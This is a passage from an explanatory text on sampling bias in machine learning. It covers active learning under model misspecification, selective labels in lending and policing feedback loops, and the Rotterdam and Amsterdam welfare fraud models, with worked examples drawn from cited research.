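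The average in this formula is over outcomes not yet observed, so the computer draws them from the model's own predictions. A wrong model class can therefore affect which measurements are selected. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that the score can then favour measurements that the model predicts will be highly informative but that yield less information than expected from the real process. That paper and Tang and colleagues both propose modified selection rules.

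### A selection step by hand

Suppose the clinic wants to predict the loss of kidney function, y, from age alone. Let x be age, rescaled to run from 0 for the youngest adult to 1 for the oldest, with every age equally common. The true relationship is y = x², and the clinic fits a straight line, y = a + bx. For models of this kind with normally distributed noise of variance σ², Sloman and colleagues derive a closed form, which one can write as

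$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\phi^\top S\,\phi}{\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \phi=\begin{pmatrix}1\\x\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix S holds the current variances and covariance of a and b, and φᵀSφ is the variance of the line's height at x. Each new label adds φφᵀ/σ² to the inverse of S. Let a and b start out independent with variance 1, let σ² be 0.25, and let the clinic choose among patients at the two ends and in the middle. The scores, in bits, are:

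| Test | Youngest (x = 0) | Middle (x = 0.5) | Oldest (x = 1) | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.58 | Oldest |
| Second | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.46 | Youngest |
| Third | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.43 | Oldest |

However long the clinic continues, it never chooses a patient from the middle of the age range. For any S, φᵀSφ is a U-shaped function of x, so its largest value over a range of ages is at one end. With enough tests, the fitted line passes through the true values at both ends, which gives y = x. This line is right on average for the patients the clinic tested, but at x = 0.5 it predicts a loss of 0.5 where the truth is 0.25. Its average squared distance from the truth is 1/30, six times that of the best line, y = x − 1/6, which a large random sample would have found.

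If the true relationship were a straight line, testing patients at the two ends of the age range would be an excellent plan, because those ages determine a line more precisely than any other pair. With a curve, y = a + bx + cx², the same score would also select patients in the middle, since two ages cannot determine three parameters. The clinic's choice of a line therefore affects the fit and also removes the tests that would have shown the line to be wrong.

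The calculation of S does not use the outcomes y. Sloman and colleagues point out that, as a result, in linear models with a fixed noise variance, the inputs that the score selects do not depend on the outcomes observed. The clinic could list all its tests before carrying out the first, and no result, however surprising, would redirect a test to a middle-aged patient. In non-linear models, such as logistic regression, the results do affect the choice.

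### Simulations with a known truth

Sloman and colleagues simulated this situation with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 100. The true curve was always a quadratic with randomly drawn coefficients, plus noise with a standard deviation of 100. They fitted a line, a quadratic and a cubic, each with 100 observations added one at a time, and chose the inputs either by expected information gain or at random from the target distribution. They ran 1,000 simulated experiments and measured the error on 100 new random observations as the negative log likelihood, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what happened.

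For the quadratic and the cubic, which both contain the truth, adaptive sampling reduced the error faster than random sampling, and both arms ended near the lowest error possible. For the line, adaptive sampling ended with a higher error than random sampling. They define active learning bias as the proportion by which the target error exceeds that of the best-in-class predictor:

$$\mathrm{ALB}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[L(\text{model trained on adaptive data})\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[L(\text{best-in-class predictor})\big]}-1$$

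Under squared loss, the clinic's line has a bias of (0.25 + 1/30) / (0.25 + 1/180) − 1, or about 11%. The bias is this small, despite a sixfold difference in the distance from the truth, because both errors include the noise of 0.25.

The bias grew with the degree of misspecification. In a workshop version of the paper, Sloman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the two across the simulated experiments. A linear model selects the same inputs however curved the true relationship is, although the researchers had expected a more misspecified model to select worse ones. The same skewed sample produces a larger error when the true relationship is more curved. If the clinic's true relationship were y = 2x², the model would select the same patients, but the excess squared error would be four times as large.

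Sloman and colleagues then raised the model's assumed noise from a standard deviation of 100 to 1,000, leaving the true noise at 100. Adaptive and random sampling now ended with almost the same error. The higher assumed noise might have helped by changing which inputs the score selected. To check, they reran the simulations with the higher assumed noise but the inputs selected under the lower one. The bias fell by nearly as much, so the change in inputs explains almost none of the improvement.

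Much of it probably comes from how the loss is calculated. For a normal distribution, a miss of size m adds m²/(2σ²) to the negative log likelihood. A miss of 300 therefore adds 4.5 when σ is 100 and 0.045 when σ is 1,000, but the prediction is still off by 300. The wider distribution also adds ln 10, about 2.3, to the loss on every case. A clinic that uses the stated range of uncertainty would benefit from the wider range, because it would know not to trust the model too far, but one that acts on the predicted value alone would gain little. Sloman and colleagues also acknowledge that assuming more noise weakens the conclusions researchers can draw from limited observations.

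A smaller set of simulations used a yes-or-no outcome instead of a numerical one. The true model was a quadratic logistic regression, and the model class was linear logistic regression. Adaptive sampling did worse than random sampling at all three noise levels tried. Assuming a higher noise level reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

### A model of risky choice

The last experiment by Sloman and colleagues imitates a common task in psychology, in which a person accepts or rejects gambles. Each gamble wins G dollars with probability p and otherwise loses L dollars, and rejecting it changes nothing. They generated 200 gambles at random, and the model had to predict choices across all of them. The model class was a simple form of expected utility theory, with one unknown parameter α:

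$$V=pG^{\alpha}-(1-p)L^{\alpha},\qquad P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-V}}$$

When the simulated people also followed this formula, adaptive sampling reached the best-fitting α faster than random sampling and left no lasting bias. Other simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, a better description of how people actually decide:

$$V=w(p)\,G^{\alpha}-\Lambda\,w(1-p)\,L^{\alpha}$$

The function w distorts probabilities, and a Λ above 1 makes losses weigh more than gains. For these people, adaptive sampling led to systematically higher error than random sampling. The error again tended to grow with misspecification, though less regularly than in the linear model. Assuming noisier choices again reduced the bias.

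An even bet to win or lose $10 shows how selection can avoid evidence against a model. In expected utility theory the win and loss terms cancel, so V = 0 and the predicted chance of acceptance is 50% whatever α is. A person with Λ = 1.5, α = 1 and undistorted probabilities has V = 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 and accepts only about 8% of the time, so a handful of offers would reveal that the theory does not fit her. But because every value of α makes the same prediction, the expected information gain is zero, and the computer will choose almost any other gamble instead. Expected information gain counts only information about the parameters, not evidence that the whole class of models is wrong. Uncertainty sampling would rate the even bet as highly as any gamble because its predicted chance is 50%, but the answers could never change the estimate of α.

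All the choices in this experiment were simulated, but researchers also use such methods on real people and interpret the fitted parameters as traits such as impulsivity or a taste for risk. Sloman and colleagues warn that biased estimates could lead to poor treatment recommendations.

### The missed cluster

Adaptive sampling can also overlook a group altogether. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example in which the cases lie on a line in four groups, and each model in the class labels everything to the left of a threshold negative and everything to the right positive.

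| Group, from left to right | Share of cases | True label | Misclassified at threshold w | Misclassified at threshold w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Negative | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | Positive | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive | 0 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 45% | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

The best threshold, w*, lies between groups 1 and 2. Uncertainty sampling usually starts from a few randomly chosen labels, and with ten of them there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all come from the two large groups. In that case, the first fitted threshold falls in group 3. The algorithm requests the label of the case nearest the threshold, which is also in group 3, as are all later requests. The threshold settles at w, in the middle of group 3, and stays there even with unlimited labels. The model then gives everyone in group 2 the wrong prediction with high confidence.

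If the computer starts with 50 random labels, the chance that all of them come from the large groups falls to about 0.5%, but a smaller group would require more starting labels. The algorithms that Dasgupta recommends keep every threshold that the labels have not yet ruled out and request a label wherever those thresholds disagree. If the first labels all come from groups 1 and 4, the remaining thresholds include all those between the two groups. These thresholds disagree about group 2, so the computer requests labels there.

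A wrong model class also limits how many labels any such algorithm can save. If the best rule in the class has error ν, the number of labels needed to get within ε of that error grows, in the worst case, as ν/ε² for random sampling and as ν²/ε² for the best possible adaptive method. If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, adaptive sampling can therefore cut the number of labels by a factor of roughly ten, however small ε is. The halving search in the clinic's line of patients saved far more because some cut-off was exactly right.

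The threshold w is a local minimum, because moving it slightly in either direction produces more mistakes, even though w* is better. *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018) shows why this happens, and why uncertainty sampling often works anyway. Ordinary training minimises a smooth loss, so cases far from the boundary can still affect where it ends up. Uncertainty sampling concentrates on cases near the boundary, and the paper proves that a variant of it settles at a stationary point of a smoothed count of mistakes. This explains earlier experiments in which uncertainty sampling on part of the data made fewer mistakes than training on all of it. The theory does not guarantee that this point is the best one, so the same process can improve the average and leave group 2 out.

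Adaptive sampling can do worse than random sampling for reasons other than a wrong model. *When being active is less efficient than staying passive in high dimensions* finds that this happens to sampling near the decision boundary when there are many input variables and few labels, even if the two classes do not overlap.

### Wrong labels in a rare region

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Sample Selection Through Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Deep Learning*, derive the selection probabilities that minimise the expected loss when a logistic model is correctly specified. These probabilities are higher for cases of a rare kind and for cases near the decision boundary. They then test the rule where its assumptions do not hold, on a simulated dataset of 201,000 cases of three kinds, one of which has only 1,000 cases. A random selection of 1,000 cases would include about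 five of the rare kind, and uncertainty sampling selects considerably more.

The true probability of a positive label for the rare kind is 88%. In the first version of the simulation, the labels followed that probability and uncertainty sampling worked well. In the other two, Lin and colleagues corrupted the labels of the rare kind so that the probability fell to 73% or 27%, then tested the fitted model against the uncorrupted truth. Uncertainty sampling deteriorated quickly, and under the heavier corruption it did worse than random sampling. Corrective weights on the selected cases did not prevent the loss.

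The corruption is label bias, although Lin and colleagues call it misspecification because the logistic model cannot reproduce the corrupted probabilities. The recorded labels are wrong for one kind of case and right for the others. The simulation therefore shows that a rule that favors rare cases also collects any errors in their labels. In a hospital, labels may well be least reliable for unusual patients.

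Lin and colleagues saw a similar failure with real photographs, when they trained a neural network to tell planes from cars. With 600 randomly chosen training images, it classified 88.31% of the test images correctly. With 600 chosen by a version of the uncertainty rule that also used the known labels, it classified 75.26% correctly. They suspect the rule put too much emphasis on sparse regions where the model fits badly. They found that the rule picked many highly uncertain images, but the experiment does not establish whether misspecification caused the drop.

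### Two meanings of "active learning bias"

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) uses the term "active learning bias" in a different sense from Sloman and colleagues. There it means bias that adaptive sampling causes in the estimate of a model's error. The clinic's estimate was biased when it checked its rule on unevenly chosen patients and measured an error of 8%, while the error on the register was 17%. When a model is trained on adaptively selected cases, training minimises the average error over those cases, so it optimises the wrong objective.

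One kind of bias can occur without the other. If the model class contains the truth, as with y = bx² in the two-group example, the average over selected cases is still a biased estimate of the target error, but with enough data the fitted model is right and has no excess error. The bias in that average can also go in either direction. Farquhar and colleagues expect the selected cases to make a model look worse than it is, because those cases are usually hard, but the clinic's line y = x looks better than it is because the selection rule tests only the two ages where the line is exactly right.

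Their main finding is that removing the bias in the estimate sometimes makes the trained model worse. They removed it with corrective weights. In a linear regression on data that did not follow a line, the weighted fit needed only a few labels to come close to the fit that labels for all the data would have given. They then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. The weights again removed the bias, but the network's loss and accuracy on test images became slightly worse.

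They attribute this to a second error in the opposite direction. Training fits the parameters to the sampled cases, so the training loss understates the error on new cases (overfitting), whereas choosing hard cases makes the loss overstate it. For the digits, the two errors were about equally large and partly cancelled, so after the sampling bias was removed, nothing offset the overfitting. On a similar dataset of clothing images, overfitting was the larger error, and correcting the sampling bias did not help there either. For the linear regression, overfitting was small and the correction helped.

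The bias can help a flexible model trained on little data, and it is most likely to hurt a simple model that cannot match the truth. This agrees with the least-squares bound, where the damage from a skewed mix depends on how far the model class is from the truth. But the evidence on neural networks comes from a few small image datasets, and Farquhar and colleagues measured performance over the whole test set, so predictions for a rare group could get worse while the average improves. Of 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images that they checked, only two mentioned the bias and none corrected for it.

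### Which rule works when

The best selection rule changes as labels accumulate. Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, compared rules on everyday photographs and on images of skin lesions. With few labels, it was best to select typical cases that resemble many others. Later it was best to spread the labels widely over the input space, and uncertainty sampling led only after that. They argue that a model trained on few labels estimates its own uncertainty too poorly to guide the selection. They located the two changes by fitting connected straight segments to measurements taken during training:

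| Images | Labels at the first change | Labels at the second change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 5,000 | 8,300 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 6,700 | 37,900 |
| Skin lesions | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100, with features learned beforehand from unlabelled images | 700 | 11,000 |

By the second change, the researchers had already labelled three quarters of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, so little remained to select. Learning features from unlabelled images first makes uncertainty sampling useful much earlier. The exact division into three phases is less certain. The researchers settled on three segments because that captured the main changes, but their statistical criterion for choosing the number kept improving up to five, the most they tried. They also found the changes after the runs had finished. Machnio and colleagues built a strategy that switches rules at those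 points, and it beat the fixed rules, but a modeller in the middle of a project would not know where the points lie.

Selecting typical cases disadvantages rare groups because it favours dense parts of the data. Machnio and colleagues observed that it eventually picks redundant cases there. A small group may therefore not be sampled until the second phase, which a project with a budget of a few hundred labels may never reach.

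Materials scientists face the same problem when they use adaptive sampling to decide which compounds to simulate or synthesise. Nair and Foppa report that many of these workflows select cases only by how much they would improve the model, and that nobody in the field has systematically tested corrective weights. The models often underestimate their own uncertainty, so the workflows select well-explored materials over unfamiliar ones. Researchers can recalibrate the uncertainty estimates only against materials that already have labels, though the estimates matter most for unlabelled materials.

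If the starting data are skewed, adaptive sampling may skew them further. Databases of crystals, for instance, contain few structures with low symmetry. Nair and Foppa describe a remedy by Zhang and colleagues, who selected crystals by how much they added to the variety of structures in the data and ignored the model's predictions. This improved coverage of the rarer structures, and models trained on the selected crystals outperformed models trained on a random sample. Across many materials datasets, though, selection without a model does worse on average than selection with one, because it ignores how the structures relate to the property of interest.

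Testing the selection rules on existing data does not reliably identify the best one. Nair and Foppa cite a search for stiff perovskites, a family of crystals, in which Boley and colleagues compared several rules on materials that already had labels. A Gaussian process, a model that supplies its own uncertainty estimates, combined with a standard rule for finding improvements, did no better than random selection. When they ran the same search on new candidates, computing each material's stiffness as they went, that combination clearly beat the others. The existing data contained too few very stiff materials to show the difference.

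## Data collected only where an earlier decision pointed

A bank chooses borrowers to earn interest from them, and a welfare office investigates people to find fraud. Both collect training data as a by-product, but only about the people they picked. The bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and the office never learns whether a recipient it left alone was breaking the rules. This problem, called selective labels, also affects the clinic's old records. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, point out that it arises in almost every setting where researchers have studied fair prediction. For instance, a judge can find out whether a defendant would flee only by releasing them.

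### Choosing in order to act

Adaptive sampling tests cases whose outcomes are uncertain. A lender does nearly the opposite by approving the applicants it is most confident will repay, so its data consist mostly of people who looked safe. If it never lends below some cut-off, the density ratio of applicants to borrowers is infinite there.

Covariate shift holds if recorded inputs alone decided who entered the data, which statisticians call "missing at random". Kallus and Zhou find this assumption appropriate in their examples because nobody can observe the outcome before deciding. But a loan officer, like the clinic's doctors who noticed swollen ankles, can observe things that predict the outcome but aren't recorded.

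Suppose 100 applicants have identical files and 60 of them would repay. A loan officer interviews them all and lends to the 50 who impress her most, of whom 40 repay. The bank's records then show an 80% repayment rate for people with this file, but the true rate is 60%, and the rate among those she rejected is 40%. A model that learns from these records will predict 80% for every such applicant. More data of the same kind would not correct this, and neither would a richer model class. Kallus and Zhou also mention applicants who turn down a loan because they have another option. If a rival bank attracts the most reliable ones, the recorded rate will be too low.

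### Two districts and an urn

The skew can grow when each decision depends on the data that earlier decisions produced. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this for software that sends police patrols to the places with the most recorded crime. In its simplest model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball, marked A or B, for each recorded crime. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district marked on it. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball with the same mark.

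Suppose first that the two districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with six A balls and four B balls. A's share of the balls settles at a random value instead of 50%, so the officer never learns that the rates are equal. The random value has a mean of 60% and lies between 45% and 75% about two-thirds of the time.

Now let a visit to A uncover a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If B's current share of the balls is x, the next ball added is a B ball with probability

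$$\frac{0.11\,x}{0.10\,(1-x)+0.11\,x}$$

At x = 50% this is 52.4%, and at x = 90% it is 90.8%. The result exceeds x at every share between 0% and 100%, so B's share keeps drifting upwards. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B, although B has only 52.4% of the crime.

Reaching the long-run result can take a very long time, however. Leaving chance aside, an urn that starts with ten balls of each kind would need more than 300 billion recorded crimes before B's share reached 90%. With rates this close, chance in the first few records matters far more than the one-point difference between the districts.

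The drift is faster when the rates differ more and the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated both effects with data from Oakland, California. The district with the most police records had an estimated 3.69 drug use incidents a day and the next had 2.82, so the first should receive 56.7% of the patrols sent to the two. Each ball had a 1% probability of disappearing after every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent to the first district converged to 100%. They also compared that district with a randomly chosen one, where the estimated rate was 2.36 incidents a day. The police had recorded 609 incidents in the first district and 7 in the other, a far larger gap than in the estimated rates.

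Residents also report crimes, and their reports do not depend on where the patrols go. If the urn gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, B's share in the example with rates of 10% and 11% settles at 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. In the Oakland comparison, the formula gives the first district about 60%, where the correct share is 56.7%. Reports therefore remove most of the distortion if residents of both districts report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

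The loop arises because the urn records crimes but not visits. Over 1,000 days with 900 visits to A and 100 to B, the officer discovers about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. The counts make A look eight times as criminal, but dividing by the visits gives the true rates of 10% and 11%. The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose has the same effect. After each discovery, the officer draws a second ball and keeps the new record only if that ball represents the other district. She therefore keeps 10% of A's 90 records and 90% of B's 11, which leaves 9 and 9.9, the same ratio as the true rates. This discards about 82 of the 101 records. Weighting the records, which a later section covers, would avoid discarding any.

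They also applied the filter to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program. In 300 simulated runs of one year each, its predictions then fluctuated around the correct proportion but remained noisy. The filter works only if every district has a known, nonzero chance of a visit. If the police always patrol the top-ranked district, the filter has no records from the other one to keep. The filter also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search more people per visit in one district, that district's corrected count will still be too high.

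### Why a fairness adjustment can fail

To reduce unfairness, a lender might adjust its model after training. One common method, from Hardt, Price and Srebro, gives each group its own cut-off, chosen so that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in every group. But the lender can calculate that chance only among people it has lent to. Kallus and Zhou study what happens when it applies the resulting cut-offs to all applicants.

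They assume that the score equals the true probability of repayment, so the model class is right, and that past decisions depended only on recorded inputs, so covariate shift holds. Even under these favorable assumptions, the adjustment can fail. In the following example, creditworthy applicants in both groups have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, but the bank used to demand more of group B.

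| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score at which the bank used to lend | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Cut-off that approves 80% of creditworthy past borrowers | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Share of all creditworthy applicants above that cut-off | 80% | 40% |

The rule is fair on the bank's own data, with 80% approval in both groups. Among all applicants, though, a creditworthy member of B is half as likely to be approved as a creditworthy member of A. The bank lent only to B's strongest applicants, so B's creditworthy members look stronger in the data than they are, and the adjustment sets B's cut-off too high.

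Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt". They prove that the adjusted rule disadvantages the group that past decision makers screened more harshly. This holds if screening raised both groups' scores in the data and raised one group's by more over the relevant range of cut-offs. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the result applied to every adjusted rule that approved between 58% and 95% of creditworthy past borrowers.

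They then looked at New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon and adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it targeted 11% of innocent people in each racial group. They estimated that in the city as a whole it would target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of innocent Black people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

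These estimates rest on a strong assumption. The inputs include the officers' reasons for suspicion, and Kallus and Zhou assume that these reasons would apply as often to people who weren't stopped as to people stopped in the same precinct and racial group. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the theoretical result doesn't depend on them.

### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, working for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, obtained the model, its code and, by accident, its training data, as they describe in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The model used 500 decision trees to turn 315 inputs into a risk score. Each year, officials investigated about 1,000 of the roughly 30,000 recipients, picking those with the highest scores. According to Lighthouse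 Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, hundreds of people have lost their benefits after such investigations.

The city trained the model on people it had already investigated. It had picked some at random and others through anonymous tips, the model's own earlier selections, or "theme investigations", which could cover all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had broken some rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. People under 27 made up 6.9% of recipients, so a representative dataset of the same size would have held about 880 of them. The training data held 52, which gives a density ratio of about 17.

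Yet age influenced the score nearly three times as much as any other input, and the model gave young people higher scores. A model with 500 trees can represent almost any relation between age and fraud, so the main problem is probably not that the model class was too simple. More likely, 52 cases were too few and investigators had picked them in unusual ways.

How people entered the data can distort a model's predictions even when there are many cases. Braun and colleagues give an example in which women enter more often through tips, and tips uncover more fraud than theme investigations do. Suppose tips uncover fraud 60% of the time and theme investigations 40%. If 80% of the women and 20% of the men in the data came from tips, the recorded fraud rates would be 56% and 44%, even if women and men on welfare broke the rules equally often. The covariate shift assumption fails here unless the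 model's inputs include how the city picked each person. Braun and colleagues do not know which groups, if any, this affected in Rotterdam.

Braun and colleagues fed the model copies of the training data with only one characteristic changed. It rated 2.2 times as many people high-risk when everyone had poor Dutch as when everyone had good Dutch. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. Rotterdam refused to release the outcomes of the investigations, so the researchers could not test whether the higher scores were wrong. The evidence shows that the selection was badly skewed and that scores differed between groups, but not for whom the model made the most mistakes.

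The city's auditors had warned in 2021 that the algorithm could produce biased results. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* singled out low literacy as an input that could stand in for another characteristic. The city stopped using the model that year, after changing the inputs four times without removing the bias. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, a Dutch article on the audits, suggests that the city should have trained on all recipients instead of only those it had investigated. But the city could not have done this, because nobody knows whether the people it didn't investigate committed fraud.

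Rotterdam chose a random sample as the feasible substitute. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) states that the replacement model will be trained only on data from people the city invited at random, so that bias from earlier methods does not carry over. Investigators also do not know how the city selected each person, which should keep their suspicions from affecting the label.

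### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam prepared its model more carefully. The model, Smart Check, predicted which new welfare applications deserved an investigation, using only 15 inputs, which did not include gender or ethnicity. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's tests in detail. Like Rotterdam, Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations. Investigators had judged more than half of the applications in that data worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of all applicants.

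The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training cases. Among applications that investigators had found suspicious, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other applications. In a new test, the gap almost disappeared.

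In a live pilot in 2023, the bias came back in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation found something hardly changed. Amsterdam shelved the model in November 2023. The city had prepared better than Rotterdam, but the model did not do what it wanted. The city also could not compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had replaced them entirely.

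Lighthouse Reports attributes the surplus of investigations to the mismatch between the training data and ordinary applicants, and notes that a higher threshold would have fixed the surplus. It does not identify a cause of the reversed bias. The new weights changed how much each past investigation counted, but could not add information about kinds of applicants nobody had investigated.

### Investigating people in order to learn

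One remedy is exploration, or acting on some cases mainly to learn their outcomes. Greece did this when it reserved border tests for travellers it knew little about. Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen tested exploration on simulated card payments in *Look and You Will Find It*. Men and women committed fraud at the same true rate of 10%, but the starting data showed 30% for one group and 5% for the other. Each day 3,340 payments arrived, analysts checked 5% of them, and the model was retrained on the results.

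When the analysts checked only the payments with the highest scores, the gap between the groups tended to grow. If they could check 10% of payments instead of 1%, the extra variety partly corrected it. Weerts and colleagues then reserved 10%, 25% or 50% of the checks for exploration. At a low rate, choosing these payments at random spread the checks more evenly between the groups but did not reduce the prediction errors. Ten per cent of 167 daily checks is only about 17 payments, which contain one or two frauds. Uncertainty sampling worked better and narrowed the gaps in error.

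That is weak evidence for uncertainty sampling in general. The analysts in the simulation made no mistakes, and Weerts and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure the effect of chance. They also gave both groups the same true fraud rate, so a more accurate model was bound to treat them more alike.

Van Liebergen, Schaaphok and Sileno found in *ReSGrAL* that adaptive sampling can make a model more unequal than the dataset it samples from. They measured unfairness as the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. In their artificial data, the labels marked some women as fraudulent more often than men, so a model that learns those labels well will flag women more often. The two studies are compatible because exploration can correct a skewed sample but not biased labels.

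Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, limit how far exploration may go. Their lender approves everyone whose score is above the current cut-off θ. It also approves applicants with scores between a lower bound LB and θ, each with a small probability ε. Below LB it approves nobody. The bound depends on the estimated distribution of scores among applicants who would default. With F̂ as the share of them below a given score and ω̂ as a reference point such as their median, it satisfies

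$$\hat F(\mathrm{LB}) = 2\hat F(\hat\omega)-\hat F(\theta)$$

If 80% of the estimated defaulters score below the cut-off and the reference point ω̂ is their median score, LB lies at the 20th percentile (2 × 50 − 80). If the lender moves the reference point to the 60th percentile, LB rises to the 40th and fewer of the riskiest applicants get loans.

By construction, ω̂ should be the median score of the defaulters between LB and θ. If more than half of the defaulters the lender observes there score above ω̂, the estimate is too low, and the lender raises it. Above the cut-off, the lender approves everyone but uses only a fraction ε of them for the estimates, since otherwise they would outnumber the explored cases. The random approvals also help with unrecorded facts, such as the impression an applicant made. A coin toss cannot depend on these facts, so repayment among the applicants it selects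 is representative of everyone with the same score.

Yang and colleagues prove that a lender who never explores always overestimates the scores of the applicants as a whole, and that the estimates of a lender who explores within the bound converge to the truth. The second result assumes that each distribution has a single peak and that its shape is known except for one parameter, so the lender must have the right model class. The lender has no data below LB, just as the modeller who sampled only group A had none on group B, and would not notice if the shape there were different. In an appendix, they extend the method to a normal distribution with two unknown parameters.

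Convergence also requires enough data. In a test on the census income records, the group of non-white high earners contained only 1,080 people, and the estimate for them was still inaccurate when the data ran out. It would have converged if artificial cases had been added.

The best depth of exploration depends on how mistakes are weighted. In simulations, lenders who explored further down the scale made fewer wrong decisions in total because they learned faster. But when Yang and colleagues gave more weight to mistakes further from the cut-off, the more cautious lenders did better.

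These counts include only the lender's costs. An applicant who gets a loan through exploration and repays it benefits from credit that the old rule would have denied her, but one who defaults may be left with debts and a worse credit record. A fairness constraint can apply to the lender's ordinary cut-offs, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method places none on exploration, so one group may receive more of these loans, and the risks that come with them, than another.

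In fraud detection, being selected is mostly a burden. Rotterdam's data-protection assessment describes a re-investigation as having a considerable impact on the person, and the city's random sample selects people who are not under suspicion. The city would have to investigate about 4,300 randomly selected recipients to collect 300 cases of people under 27. At the 21% rate, about 3,400 of the 4,300 would have done nothing wrong. The city could reach 300 much sooner by selecting young people on purpose, but then only young people would bear the burden of improving the model's predictions about them.

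## How much a group's share of the data matters

The value of investigating more young people in Rotterdam depends on how much the extra cases would improve predictions for them. Many fairness remedies assume that a group with little data gets worse predictions and that more data from that group will fix this. Experiments confirm this for some groups, but for others, their share of the data makes almost no difference.

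### A formula for a group's error

Rolf and colleagues model the error on group g as

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g$$

Here n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the total across all groups. Only the group's own cases can reduce the first term, while cases from any group can reduce the second. The exponents p and q determine how fast the two terms shrink. The floor δ_g remains however much data the modeller collects.

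Suppose an outcome depends on d inputs in the same way in two groups, except that it is higher by a constant in one of them. The modeller can estimate a group's constant only from that group's cases, but can use every case to estimate the d shared coefficients. For least squares, Rolf and colleagues derive a group error equal to the noise variance times 1 + 1/n_g, plus a term of order d/n. With 10 inputs and 1,000 cases, 50 of them from the group, the avoidable error is about 2% of the noise variance from estimating the constant and 1% from estimating the coefficients. If the modeller fits a separate model for each group, other groups' data don't help and τ is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model class reflects this, σ is zero and the group's share doesn't matter.

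Rolf and colleagues assume that the task is well specified. If it isn't, the error from using the wrong model class ends up in δ, which is then no longer constant. In the two-group example, the straight line's error for group B has a floor of 25.7 when B supplies 2% of the data and 0.36 when it supplies half. The formula includes the group's number of cases but not its share of the data, so a curve fitted at one mix can be badly wrong at another.

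### The best share for a small group

If p is the same for every group, the formula gives the allocation that minimises the average error on the population. With γ_g as the group's share of the population, its best share of the data is

$$\alpha_g^*=\frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h(\gamma_h\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

At the clinic, 20% of registered patients are 60 or over. If σ² is the same for both age groups and p = 1, the best share of the data for older patients is √0.2 / (√0.2 + √0.8), or one third. For σ² = 20 and 1,000 tests, the table shows the part of the error that a group's own data can reduce.

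| Tests under 60 / 60 and over | Error under 60 | Error 60 and over | Average on the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 / 200 (as on the register) | 2.5% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| 667 / 333 (best average) | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 500 / 500 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 200 / 800 (the doctors' choice) | 10.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |

Moving 133 tests from younger to older patients raises the error for younger patients by half a percentage point and lowers it for older patients by four. The first few hundred cases from any group improve its predictions more than later ones do, and the larger group already has many. Rolf and colleagues prove that if σ is equal across groups, every group smaller than the average group should have at least its population share of the data. A group with a larger σ should have even more, because it needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

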